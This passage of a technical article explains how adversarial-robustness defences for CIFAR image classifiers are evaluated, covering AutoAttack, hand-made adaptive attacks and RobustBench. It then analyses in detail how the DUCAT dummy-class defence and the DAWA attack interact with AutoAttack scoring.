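The test also changed the ranking of the defences. Among the CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the two highest reported robust accuracies were 68.7%, from Zhang and Xu (2020), and 66.9%, from Wang and Zhang (2019). Under AutoAttack, their accuracy fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, below the 44.04% of the much older network by Mądry and colleagues. A model by Carmon and colleagues (2019), which uses adversarial training with additional data, ranked first. Its accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%.

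### Three defences, attack by attack

Results for three CIFAR-10 models show how differently the four attacks can behave. Figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly. The budget was 8/255 for the first two models and 0.031, or about 7.9/255, for the third.

| | Pang and colleagues (2020) | Wang and Zhang (2019) | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52 | 92.82 | 79.28 |
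| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 31.4 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 89.48 | 69.62 | 39.99 |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | 0.00 | 29.73 | 32.34 |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00 | 29.10 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 66.77 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 26.93 | 18.50 |

Pang and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with one that moves the features the network computes from an image towards a fixed target for the image's class. The classifier picks the class with the nearest target, and the logit of a class is minus the distance to its target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With gaps this large, the cross-entropy has almost no gradient. The DLR loss and FAB don't depend on the scale of the logits, and both made the classifier misclassify every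 image.

Pang and colleagues also published a version with adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%. That is close to the score of the network by Mądry and colleagues, but the two networks differ in size and design, so the comparison is weak evidence of the new loss's effect.

The model by Wang and Zhang uses a fast form of adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 69.62% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 66.77% under Square Attack. Both figures seem to confirm the published 66.9%, but both are about 40 points too high. Agreement between a gradient attack and a black-box attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Five restarts of the untargeted DLR attack left accuracy at 36.58%, almost seven points higher than the targeted form did. The full ensemble broke 217 more of the 10,000 test images than FAB, the best single attack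 on this model.

Xiao and colleagues set out to make gradients useless. In an ordinary network, each layer passes its values through a simple function before handing them to the next layer. Their function, called k-winners-take-all, keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } v, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

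A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the $k$ largest, making the network's output jump. FAB's linear estimate of the class boundary is then useless, and FAB broke no images. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did best, but the other attacks broke 194 images that it missed.

### What the mix of attacks adds

For each model, Croce and Hein compared its accuracy under each attack with its accuracy under the best single attack on that model. They used an attack's largest gap across the models to measure how badly it can fail.

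| Attack | Models on which it beat the reported figure, of 49 | Worst failure, in points | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 | 89.5 | Pang and colleagues (2020) |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | 45 | 11.9 | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Targeted FAB | 39 | 58.8 | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Square Attack | 17 | 88.5 | Pang and colleagues (2019) |

Croce and Hein give 70 percentage points as Square Attack's largest shortfall. That matches the models in their main results, but their appendix contains a larger gap. An ensemble of networks by Pang and colleagues (2019) had 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under the targeted DLR attack.

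Most defence papers of the time relied on PGD with the cross-entropy loss or on weaker attacks. Even an improved cross-entropy attack would have corrected fewer than half of the published figures. The targeted DLR attack comes closest to being sufficient alone, but on MNIST it was weaker than Square Attack, which improved on the published figures for all nine MNIST models. An evaluator cannot know beforehand which attack will fail on a new defence. With four dissimilar attacks, the score is too high only if all four fail on the same image.

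Croce and Hein also attacked six randomised models, using averaged gradients. They tested three of the models at two budgets, which gave nine results in total. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the published one in all nine cases, and the difference was more than 10 points in seven. For one model, by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), the figure fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. The published values for that paper are approximate because Croce and Hein had to estimate them from results at other budgets.

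Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as "the ultimate adversarial attack". They wanted it to become "the minimal test for any new defense".

### Hand-made attacks on the same defences

In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences by hand and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included some form of adaptive attack. Croce and Hein also tested four of these defences, which allows a rough comparison between fixed and tailored attacks.

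| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 (DenseNet-121) and 50.0 (ResNet-18) | 18.50 (DenseNet-121) | 0.16 (ResNet-18) |
| Fixed target points, Pang and colleagues (2020) | 31.4 | 0.00 | under 0.5 |
| Voting networks, Pang and colleagues (2019) | 30.4 at $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 0.00 at $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 0 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
| ME-Net | 40.8 | 18.2 | 13 to 15 |
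| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 | 32 |

The k-winners-take-all defence is the clearest case of a model that kept some accuracy under AutoAttack but almost none under a hand-made attack. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on it for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction. It stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the image, so a gradient taken at one point describes only the flat stretch around it.

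Their attack therefore averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image before each of its 100 steps. That is two million gradients per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack computes. The attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 0.16%, and that of a version with ordinary training from a claimed 13.1% to zero. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no other defence keeps more than 40%, so k-winners-take-all had made adversarial training less effective.

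AutoAttack's 18.50% comes from a different network, a DenseNet-121, so the difference between 18.50% and 0.16% doesn't isolate what AutoAttack missed. Croce and colleagues later measured this more directly by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once on the DenseNet-121. Accuracy fell to 7.40%, eleven points below AutoAttack's figure.

Both approaches reduced the voting networks' accuracy to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why an automatic attack was enough. The original evaluation had run PGD for only ten iterations, and the paper reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, and three restarts lowered it to 7%. They finished with an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the class boundary towards it. Most of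 the apparent robustness had come from a poor step size and too few iterations, and AutoAttack does not leave either setting to the evaluator.

ME-Net hides random pixels of an image and reconstructs it before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original attack, which used one random choice of hidden pixels per step, and measured 35% accuracy, or 50% with adversarial training. Averaging the gradient over 40 random choices reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version further than this hand-made attack did. However, the two groups may have tested different variants of ME-Net, and Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images.

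Tramèr and colleagues write that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the four defences, while their own attacks broke both completely. They do not name the two, but one must be the k-winners-take-all network. The other is most likely ME-Net, although their attack left it with 13% to 15% accuracy and so did not break it completely.

Tramèr et al. conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because, as an informal rule, someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. The k-winners-take-all network is a real example. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many of the thirteen defences they studied, such as those that try to detect adversarial examples. They advise treating existing attacks as "a useful sanity check", concentrating the evaluation on attacks built for the defence, and moving the other results to an appendix. Croce and Hein's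 "minimal test" is compatible with most of this, but the two groups disagree about which number a paper should put first.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack but also allowed tailored attacks. Anyone can propose a model for its leaderboards if a public paper describes the method and the authors share the trained network with the maintainers. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily based on its authors' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the network.

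The rules exclude three kinds of classifier:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are zero.** A model that rounds its input to a few levels gives the same output for all nearby images, so gradient attacks have nothing to follow. Attacks that use only the outputs still work but are generally weaker. An evaluator can also replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique known as BPDA, but the right approximation depends on the defence.
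- **Classifiers with random components.** Averaging gradients often helps but is not always enough, and robust accuracy needs a different definition for such models.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of the input before they classify it. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or extremely expensive, and evaluators usually need losses designed for the particular defence.

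Croce and colleagues argue that most defences of these kinds make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and would relax them if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded models. For now, they consider reliable figures more important than opening the benchmark to every defence. The rules therefore exclude all the randomised models from the 2020 test and newer defences that rely on randomness, however robust they are.

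The k-winners-take-all network breaks none of the three rules. Its gradients are misleading but not zero, it gives the same answer every time, and it does not search. Croce and colleagues responded by adding a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. When they published the benchmark, this network was the only listed model that had triggered the warning.

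Next to the AutoAttack score, each RobustBench leaderboard has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which determines the ranking. This is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation that the maintainers have accepted. The project describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$, the best known accuracy differs from the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 99 entries, in ten cases by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Where the two agree, it may be only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

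These are the first two places on the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes:

| Leaderboard | Rank | Model | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | The same network with the MeanSparse add-on | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% |
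| CIFAR-100 | 2 | The same network with the MeanSparse add-on | 44.78% | 42.25% |

With AutoAttack alone, the order would be reversed on both leaderboards. The lower figures for MeanSparse come from APGD combined with BPDA.

The leaderboard also shows progress over several years. The model by Carmon and colleagues, which came first in the 2020 test with 59.53%, is now 36th. The leading CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with 300 million synthetic images, scores 14 points higher. The two scores can be compared because they come from the same test, which was not true of the figures that defence papers published before 2020.

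### Why researchers adopted the pair

Earlier attempts at a common benchmark had failed for practical reasons. RobustML, a website that collected robustness claims, ran no attacks of its own and relied on volunteers to test the models, but too few did. Another, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging results over several attacks instead of reporting the worst case. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 compared defences only until a deadline. RobustBench gives every eligible model at least one demanding test, counts the worst result for each image and stays open to new entries.

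AutoAttack also needs an acceptable amount of computation, which Croce and Hein estimated to be about the same as the average used in the tested defences' original evaluations. Researchers don't have to choose a step size or design an attack, and the RobustBench library lets them evaluate a model in one line of code. The library also included more than 80 trained networks when it was published, so researchers who develop new attacks can test them on many defences. Before that, they had mostly used the same two models, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become tuned to those two.

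A ready-made attack is most useful in studies that compare many networks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) examines how the curvature of the activation function affects robustness. One of its experiments adversarially trains 150 networks, covering 50 settings in each of three families of activation function. Designing a separate attack for each network would have been impractical. Yu and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure every robust accuracy in the paper, and they call it "the community-standard ensemble attack". Their choice is reasonable because the networks are deterministic, adversarially trained and built with smooth activation functions, so there is little reason to expect masked gradients.

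If everyone uses the same fixed attack, researchers may develop defences that stop that attack and little else. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is partly why they invite outside attacks. They also say they would replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning proved consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoAttack and RobustBench as the common choice for deterministic CIFAR classifiers. The paper's own classifier starts each run from a random internal state, so Habibi and colleagues used the rand version of AutoAttack instead. The classifier scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10, almost three points above the leading score on RobustBench, but the rand version contains neither the targeted attacks nor Square Attack. Habibi and colleagues therefore cite the RobustBench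 figures only as context, compare their model mainly with other randomised defences, and run Square Attack separately.

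## Dummy-class defences: extra outputs that are mapped back to the true class

AutoAttack's margin criterion relies on the network having one output per class. Dummy-class defences add a second output for each class, meant to score highest on attacked images. When a dummy output scores highest, the system predicts the corresponding ordinary class. A dummy output can therefore outscore the true class while the final prediction stays correct, so the criterion no longer identifies the system's errors.

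The idea predates the defence that made it a problem for AutoAttack. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) describes a network with $2K$ outputs for $K$ classes, trained on original images with the label $y$ and on attacked images with the label $y+K$. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, also split every class into a clean and an adversarial one. They argue that this replaces a necessarily complicated boundary around both kinds of image with two boundaries that can be simple. Their network reached 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training.

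A year later, *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DUCAT, short for dummy classes-based adversarial training. They reported gains in both clean and robust accuracy, and DUCAT is the version other researchers have since attacked.

### How DUCAT trains a network and reads its answer

Wang and colleagues think adversarial training is too strict because it demands the original label for every attacked image. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of adversarial training and attacked each one with ten steps of PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed, and all four misclassified up to 40% of the attacked images. This overlap shows that some images are hard for all four methods. It is weaker evidence that the label requirement is the cause, because all four networks would also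 misclassify an attacked image that was close to a class boundary.

DUCAT doubles the network's last layer, so that output $y+K$ is the dummy of class $y$. It then trains on both versions of each image, with equal weight and with these labels:

| | Weight on class $y$ | Weight on its dummy, $y+K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attacked image | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues call these two-hot labels, because they can spread their weight over two outputs where an ordinary label marks only one. With the values they chose, only the original image's label is really split. Writing $x'$ for the attacked image and $p$ for the softmax probabilities over all $2K$ outputs, the training loss for one image is

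$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-0.75 \log p_y(x) - 0.25 \log p_{y+K}(x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log p_{y+K}(x')\big].$$

The first bracket is lowest when the network gives the true class 75% and its dummy 25%. The true class's logit then exceeds the dummy's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Training therefore pulls the ordinary margin of a clean image towards 1.1, however easy the image is, and makes the dummy the runner-up. The second bracket is lower when an attack pushes the dummy's logit above the true class's.

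The split label matters a good deal. When Wang and colleagues tried hard labels, with all the weight on the true class for original images and all of it on the dummy class for attacked ones, accuracy was very high under the ten-step PGD used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack. It also matters when DUCAT starts. On CIFAR-10, the network trains for 130 epochs, the first 104 with conventional adversarial training and the rest with DUCAT. When DUCAT started five epochs earlier, the network overfitted to the training attack, and accuracy was as much as 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

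When the network is in use, the system finds the highest of the $2K$ outputs and subtracts $K$ if that output is a dummy:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \leq K, \\ g - K & \text{if } g > K, \end{cases} \qquad g = \arg\max_{k = 1, \dots, 2K} z_k.$$

Wang and colleagues call this step a projection, but "remapping" is clearer here because PGD also has a projection. The remapping is a separate step that runs after the network.

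With a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, plain PGD adversarial training gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding DUCAT raised these to 88.81% and 58.61%. Gains in both at once are unusual. Wang and colleagues compared DUCAT with 18 other methods for easing the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and the highest AutoAttack accuracy among them was 53.65%.

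### The ordinary margin and the paired margin

A DUCAT system answers correctly when either output of the true pair scores highest. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, express this as a margin between the true pair and everything else:

$$m_{\text{pair}}(x) = \max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i.$$

Ties aside, the system is wrong exactly when this paired margin is negative. Take three classes, of which the first is correct:

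| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Dummy output | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Larger of the two | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The ordinary margin is the true class's own output minus the largest of the other five, which is its dummy, so it equals 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5. The paired margin is 2.5 − 1.0 = +1.5. AutoAttack's criterion counts the image as broken, even though the system maps the dummy back to class 1 and so classifies the image correctly.

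To cause a real error, the attacker has to bring both outputs of the pair below some other output. If the perturbation lowered them to 1.2 and 1.6 and raised the class 2 output to 1.9, the paired margin would be −0.3 and the system would predict class 2. The result would be the same if the dummy of class 2 reached 1.9 instead, because the system maps that output to class 2 as well.

The paired margin is never smaller than the ordinary one, so every real error also has a negative ordinary margin. But the model still classifies many inputs with a negative ordinary margin correctly.

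### Three ways to connect such a network to AutoAttack

AutoAttack is designed for models with one logit per class. When a defence has $2K$ outputs and a remapping step, the evaluator has to choose which function to attack, and that choice can raise or lower the score.

If the evaluator attacks and scores the raw outputs, AutoAttack receives all $2K$ logits and the evaluator reports the percentage it returns. The image in the example then counts as broken, although the system classifies it correctly. This understates the defence's robustness, possibly by a lot, because DUCAT trains the network to put attacked images in the dummy class. The score is also no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy, because some of the "adversarial examples" it counts cause no error.

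One way to evaluate such a defence is to run AutoAttack on the raw $2K$ logits, then remap the outputs for the altered images it returns and count how many the full system classifies correctly. This can overstate robustness because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the top logit is not the true class. If the first attack pushes an image into its own dummy class, AutoAttack saves that version and skips the other three attacks, which might have found a real error. Remapping then turns the saved version into a correct answer. If an unaltered image's own dummy class already has the highest logit, AutoAttack never attacks the image, but the final count still includes it as robust.

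The targeted attacks are also less effective. They target the nine outputs with the highest logits on the original image, excluding the true class. On CIFAR-10, a DUCAT network has 19 outputs besides the true one, and training makes the true class's dummy likely to rank first among them. In that case, one run targets the only output that is mapped back to the true class, and the other eight runs can target only eight of the 18 outputs that would cause a misclassification.

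**Merge each pair inside the function.** The evaluator returns $K$ logits, each the larger of a pair:

$$M_k = \max(z_k, z_{k+K}).$$

The ordinary margin of the merged logits equals the paired margin of the original logits, so AutoAttack's criterion is correct again without changing AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, its nine target classes are again the nine wrong classes. Levi and Kontorovich use a similar maximum, over probabilities, to define their defence's final answer. For AutoAttack, the maximum should be over logits, because its cross-entropy loss already applies a softmax.

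The maximum over each pair must be exact, because summing the pair's two probabilities gives a different decision rule. If one pair has logits 2.0 and 1.9 and another has 2.1 and −10, DUCAT selects the second pair because it has the highest single output, but summed probabilities favour the first.

| Connection | What happens to the example image | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs throughout | Counts as broken | Too low |
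| Raw attack, remapping afterwards | Leaves the test early, then counts as robust | Too high |
| Pairs merged inside the function | Stays in the test, and the next attack continues | Criterion correct |

### Which connection produced the 58.61%

Wang and colleagues report that they ran AutoAttack with default settings, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues say which outputs they gave it. Yu and colleagues' clean, PGD and AutoAttack figures for the DUCAT networks match the published ones to two decimals. The published figures are averages over three training runs, which an independent test would be unlikely to reproduce so exactly, so Yu and colleagues probably copied the AutoAttack column. The two papers still contain enough information to rank the possible choices of outputs.

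Raw scoring is very unlikely. The attack by Yu and colleagues finds real errors on all but 29.52% of the images, and each of those errors also gives a negative ordinary margin. The true value under raw scoring could therefore be no higher than 29.52%, so AutoAttack would have had to miss an easier kind of error on another 29% of the test images.

The pairs may have been merged when AutoAttack was run, but that is hard to reconcile with the numbers. AutoAttack would then have run 900 targeted iterations against the right margin on every surviving image, and still have left twice as many images correctly classified as the later attack did.

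Remapping after the attack fits best. An evaluator would do this if they regarded remapping as a run-time step unavailable to the attacker, as Wang and colleagues do. Their formula for the training attack compares only the $K$ original outputs, so that attack also targets a different decision rule from the one used for scoring.

Two of their other results also fit this explanation. The first involves TRADES, a form of adversarial training that makes its attacked images by maximising the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the altered image. Wang and colleagues suspect that such images suit the dummy classes less well. Adding DUCAT to TRADES raised the AutoAttack figure only from 47.62% to 48.17%, so the reported gain nearly disappears where the dummy classes are expected to catch less. The second result comes from a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual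 one, where adding DUCAT to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy from 0.39% to 6.74%. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the network generalises to unseen perturbations, but images that left the test early in their dummy class would produce the same advantage.

The collapse with hard labels is harder to explain under this reading, because a network trained to put every attacked image in its dummy class should do well when the remapping is applied after the attack. The reading could still be right, since a network that has overfitted to ten small PGD steps may put images attacked with Auto-PGD's larger steps in some other class.

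Yu and colleagues do not keep this distinction clear when they explain why AutoAttack fails. They write that AutoAttack reports a success once the dummy class outscores the true class, that the remapping then makes this success harmless, and that the measured robustness is therefore too high. But each success that AutoAttack reports lowers robust accuracy, so a false success makes the figure too low. Their conclusion follows only if AutoAttack stops attacking the image after the false success and the evaluator later scores that image through the remapping, a step they leave out. The mismatch they describe is real, but whether it makes the measured robustness too high or too low depends on how AutoAttack is connected to the defence.

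### The DAWA attack

The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA) pushes down both outputs of the true pair at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

$$L = a \,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{z}, y) + (1 - a)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{z}, y+K), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}.$$

Here $\tilde{z}$ is the logits divided by the gap between the two highest. This rescaling comes from an earlier loss called MIFPE and limits rounding errors. The weight $a$ moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as the true class overtakes its dummy, and the constant $c$ sets how sharp that transition is. The attack treats both the gap and the weight as constants when it computes gradients.

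Attacking only the larger output of the pair works badly, and the example shows why. This is the direct approach because the paired margin contains a maximum, and it corresponds to a weight of exactly 0 or 1. For each loss, the table shows how one gradient step pushes the logits. A plus sign means the step pushes the logit up.

| Loss | True class | Its dummy | The four other outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
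| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.72 | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| CW loss | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DAWA with a hard switch | +0.25 | −0.31 | +0.06 |
| DAWA with $c = 2$ | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

Nearly two thirds of the upward push from cross-entropy goes to the dummy. With the CW loss, the ordinary margin with its sign reversed, all of it goes to the dummy, so the loss no longer moves the image towards any wrong class. The hard switch lowers the dummy but mostly raises the true class, and it does the reverse once their order swaps. With $c = 2$ the weight $a$ is 0.27, and the step lowers both the true class and its dummy while raising every other output. The entries are small, but under an $\ell_\infty$ budget only the sign of the resulting gradient matters.

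Yu and colleagues tested values of $c$ from 0.1 to 100. On the network with PGD adversarial training and DUCAT, the attack was strongest when $c$ was about 2 and weakened as $c$ approached 100, where the function is almost a hard switch.

The rest of DAWA resembles Auto-PGD. It starts from a random point, uses the same momentum of 0.75 and shrinks its steps along a cosine curve. Before each step it computes the paired margin and stops if the margin is negative, so DAWA changes the success criterion as well as the objective. The basic version takes 100 iterations. A longer version takes 1,000 and adds targeted runs, which move the image towards both outputs of a chosen wrong class.

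### What remained of the reported robustness

Yu and colleagues ran DAWA on DUCAT combined with three kinds of adversarial training: plain PGD; MART, which puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies; and Consistency-AT, which trains the network to make similar predictions on two attacked variants of the same image. The last column, from Wang and colleagues, gives the AutoAttack result for the same training without DUCAT. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent at a budget of 8/255.

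| Training | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, DAWA (100) | DUCAT, DAWA (1,000) | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 | 46.74 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 | 46.70 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 | 47.72 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 | 25.02 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 | 25.39 |

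In every row, DUCAT left the network 7 to 17 points less robust than the same training without it. The loss is large enough that small errors in the baselines do not matter. AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on the baselines' robustness, but it has been far more reliable on adversarially trained networks with ordinary outputs. Among the 18 rival methods that Wang and colleagues listed, the least robust scored 33.35% under AutoAttack, still above 29.52%.

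DUCAT's gain in clean accuracy is undisputed. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points with PGD training but lowered robust accuracy by 17.2. The gain and loss were 2.7 and 6.9 points with MART, and 6.1 and 16.4 with Consistency-AT. MART had both the smallest gain and the smallest loss. On this evidence, DUCAT moves a network along the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, although Wang and colleagues had claimed that it breaks that trade-off.

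The simpler attacks in the same study also show the drift into the dummy class. With PGD training and DUCAT on CIFAR-10, 100 steps of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 62.71%, while the C&W attack reduced it only to 73.03%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 29.56% and 48.60%. Croce and Hein had found the CW loss clearly better than the cross-entropy on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Here the order is reversed, as expected if the attack that follows the ordinary margin most closely is also the easiest to divert into the dummy class. With MART, where DUCAT's robustness was least exaggerated, the two attacks gave almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 57.81% and 58.23%.

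Those figures also suggest that Yu and colleagues ran the simpler attacks on the raw outputs. Against merged pairs, the CW loss would have followed the paired margin, so a dummy class could not have diverted it. The study therefore compares DAWA, which has the right goal, with attacks that don't. Neither paper reports AutoAttack on a network with merged pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 29-point gap comes from the connection and how much from DAWA's loss. DAWA passed AutoAttack's published figure after only three iterations, which points to the connection, since a search that succeeds so quickly is probably not especially hard.

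There is also an inconsistency in the DAWA results. A chart near the start of the paper and the main results table both cover PGD training with DUCAT on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and they disagree for every attack:

| Attack | Chart | Results table |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60.64 | 62.71 |
| C&W | 71.72 | 73.03 |
| MIFPE | 63.10 | 65.14 |
| AutoAttack | 56.80 | 58.61 |
| DAWA, 100 iterations | 35.60 | 32.01 |
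| DAWA, 1,000 iterations | 26.42 | 29.52 |

Yu and colleagues don't explain the differences. Some values are higher and others lower, so a single change of scale cannot account for them. The chart may come from another trained copy of the network. In both sets, DUCAT's robust accuracy is far below the 46.74% that the same training reaches without it, but the size of the drop is uncertain by a few points.

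The 29.52% accuracy under DAWA is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, even though DAWA was built for this defence and has a constant that its designers could tune, while AutoAttack's settings are fixed. A real error counts however the attacker found it. As with any attack result, the true robust accuracy could be lower. DAWA uses gradients throughout, and Yu and colleagues did not add a black-box search. They also did not test several of DUCAT's results, including those for networks trained with TRADES, wider networks and networks for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

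### Whether the remapping can be a secret

Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that an attacker might work around the dummy classes, and gave two answers. First, they accept that a white-box attacker sees all $2K$ outputs, but argue that white-box knowledge does not include the remapping. Citing early papers in the field, they define such knowledge as the network's architecture, parameters, gradients and training data. The order of the dummy classes is also arbitrary, so the dummy of class $k$ need not be output $k+K$, and an attacker would have to infer the pairs from repeated queries.

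The defence could hide both the fact that it remaps dummy classes and which dummy belongs to which class. The remapping is the defence's method, which Wang and colleagues have published. Evaluators also assume that the attacker knows the method, under a rule that Carlini and colleagues took from cryptography. The pairing of dummies with classes could in principle serve as a key. With ten classes there are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible pairings.

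The mapping from dummies to true classes is also too easy to extract to serve as a key. Training gives the dummy of the true class a quarter of the probability on every clean image, so an attacker who has the weights can run a few pictures of cats through the network and see which output usually comes second. Repeating this for all ten classes recovers the mapping without querying the deployed system. The attacker could also find an image for which the network's highest output is a dummy and submit it to the system, which would return the class that dummy belongs to.

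The 58.61% could still measure robustness against an attacker who has the network but does not know how the system maps its outputs to classes. That is a much weaker threat model than the one behind the baseline figure of 46.74%, where the attacker knew everything because conventional adversarial training has no hidden step. Comparing the two figures therefore gives DUCAT credit for a difference in what the attackers knew.

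### The test with random targets

If an untargeted attack falls into the dummy class because that class is the easiest to reach, an attacker could instead push the image towards a different target. As their second answer, Wang and colleagues tested this with ten steps of targeted PGD, drawing the target at random from either the original classes or the dummies. The network trained with PGD and DUCAT was 70.23% accurate when the targets were original classes and 70.77% accurate when they were dummies, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack. They concluded that targeted attacks are no more dangerous to DUCAT than untargeted ones.

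The attack was too weak for its failure against DUCAT to support this. An image counts as broken if it can be pushed into any wrong class, but the attack tries only one, chosen at random. If an image can be pushed into only one of nine wrong classes, the attack picks that class one time in nine. The attack also did badly on networks that had no dummy classes to work around. Against plain PGD adversarial training, it left 73.02% accuracy, 21 points more than the untargeted attack did.

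Comparing the same numbers with clean accuracy even reveals a warning sign. The last column below gives the share of test images that the model classifies correctly before the attack but not after it, when the attack targets a random original class.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Random target | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92 | 73.02 | 9.90 |
| PGD with DUCAT | 88.81 | 70.23 | 18.58 |
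| Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 74.26 | 9.16 |
| Consistency-AT with DUCAT | 89.51 | 72.41 | 17.10 |
| MART | 77.93 | 70.48 | 7.45 |
| MART with DUCAT | 80.65 | 73.87 | 6.78 |

With PGD training and with Consistency-AT, the networks that had dummy classes lost nearly twice as many images to this weak attack as those without, and ended up less accurate under it even though they started out more accurate. With MART, the dummy classes made little difference. DAWA later found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where PGD training and Consistency-AT with dummy classes scored far below their baselines and MART scored closer to its own. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over all four kinds of training, including TRADES, where DUCAT lost fewer images than its baseline. Average accuracy under random targets was 72.61% without DUCAT and 72.54% with it, which they described as about equal robustness.

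Levi and Kontorovich had already described the underlying problem for their own class-splitting defence, where untargeted PGD can drift into the adversarial class that belongs to the image's true class. They made their training images with targeted PGD, choosing random targets from outside the true pair, and suggested an untargeted attack confined to the original classes as an alternative. Random targets were enough because they wanted varied training examples, but an evaluation needs the worst case for each image. AutoAttack's targeted runs on merged pairs would have tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10, with 100 iterations for each.

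## Detectors and classifiers that can refuse to answer

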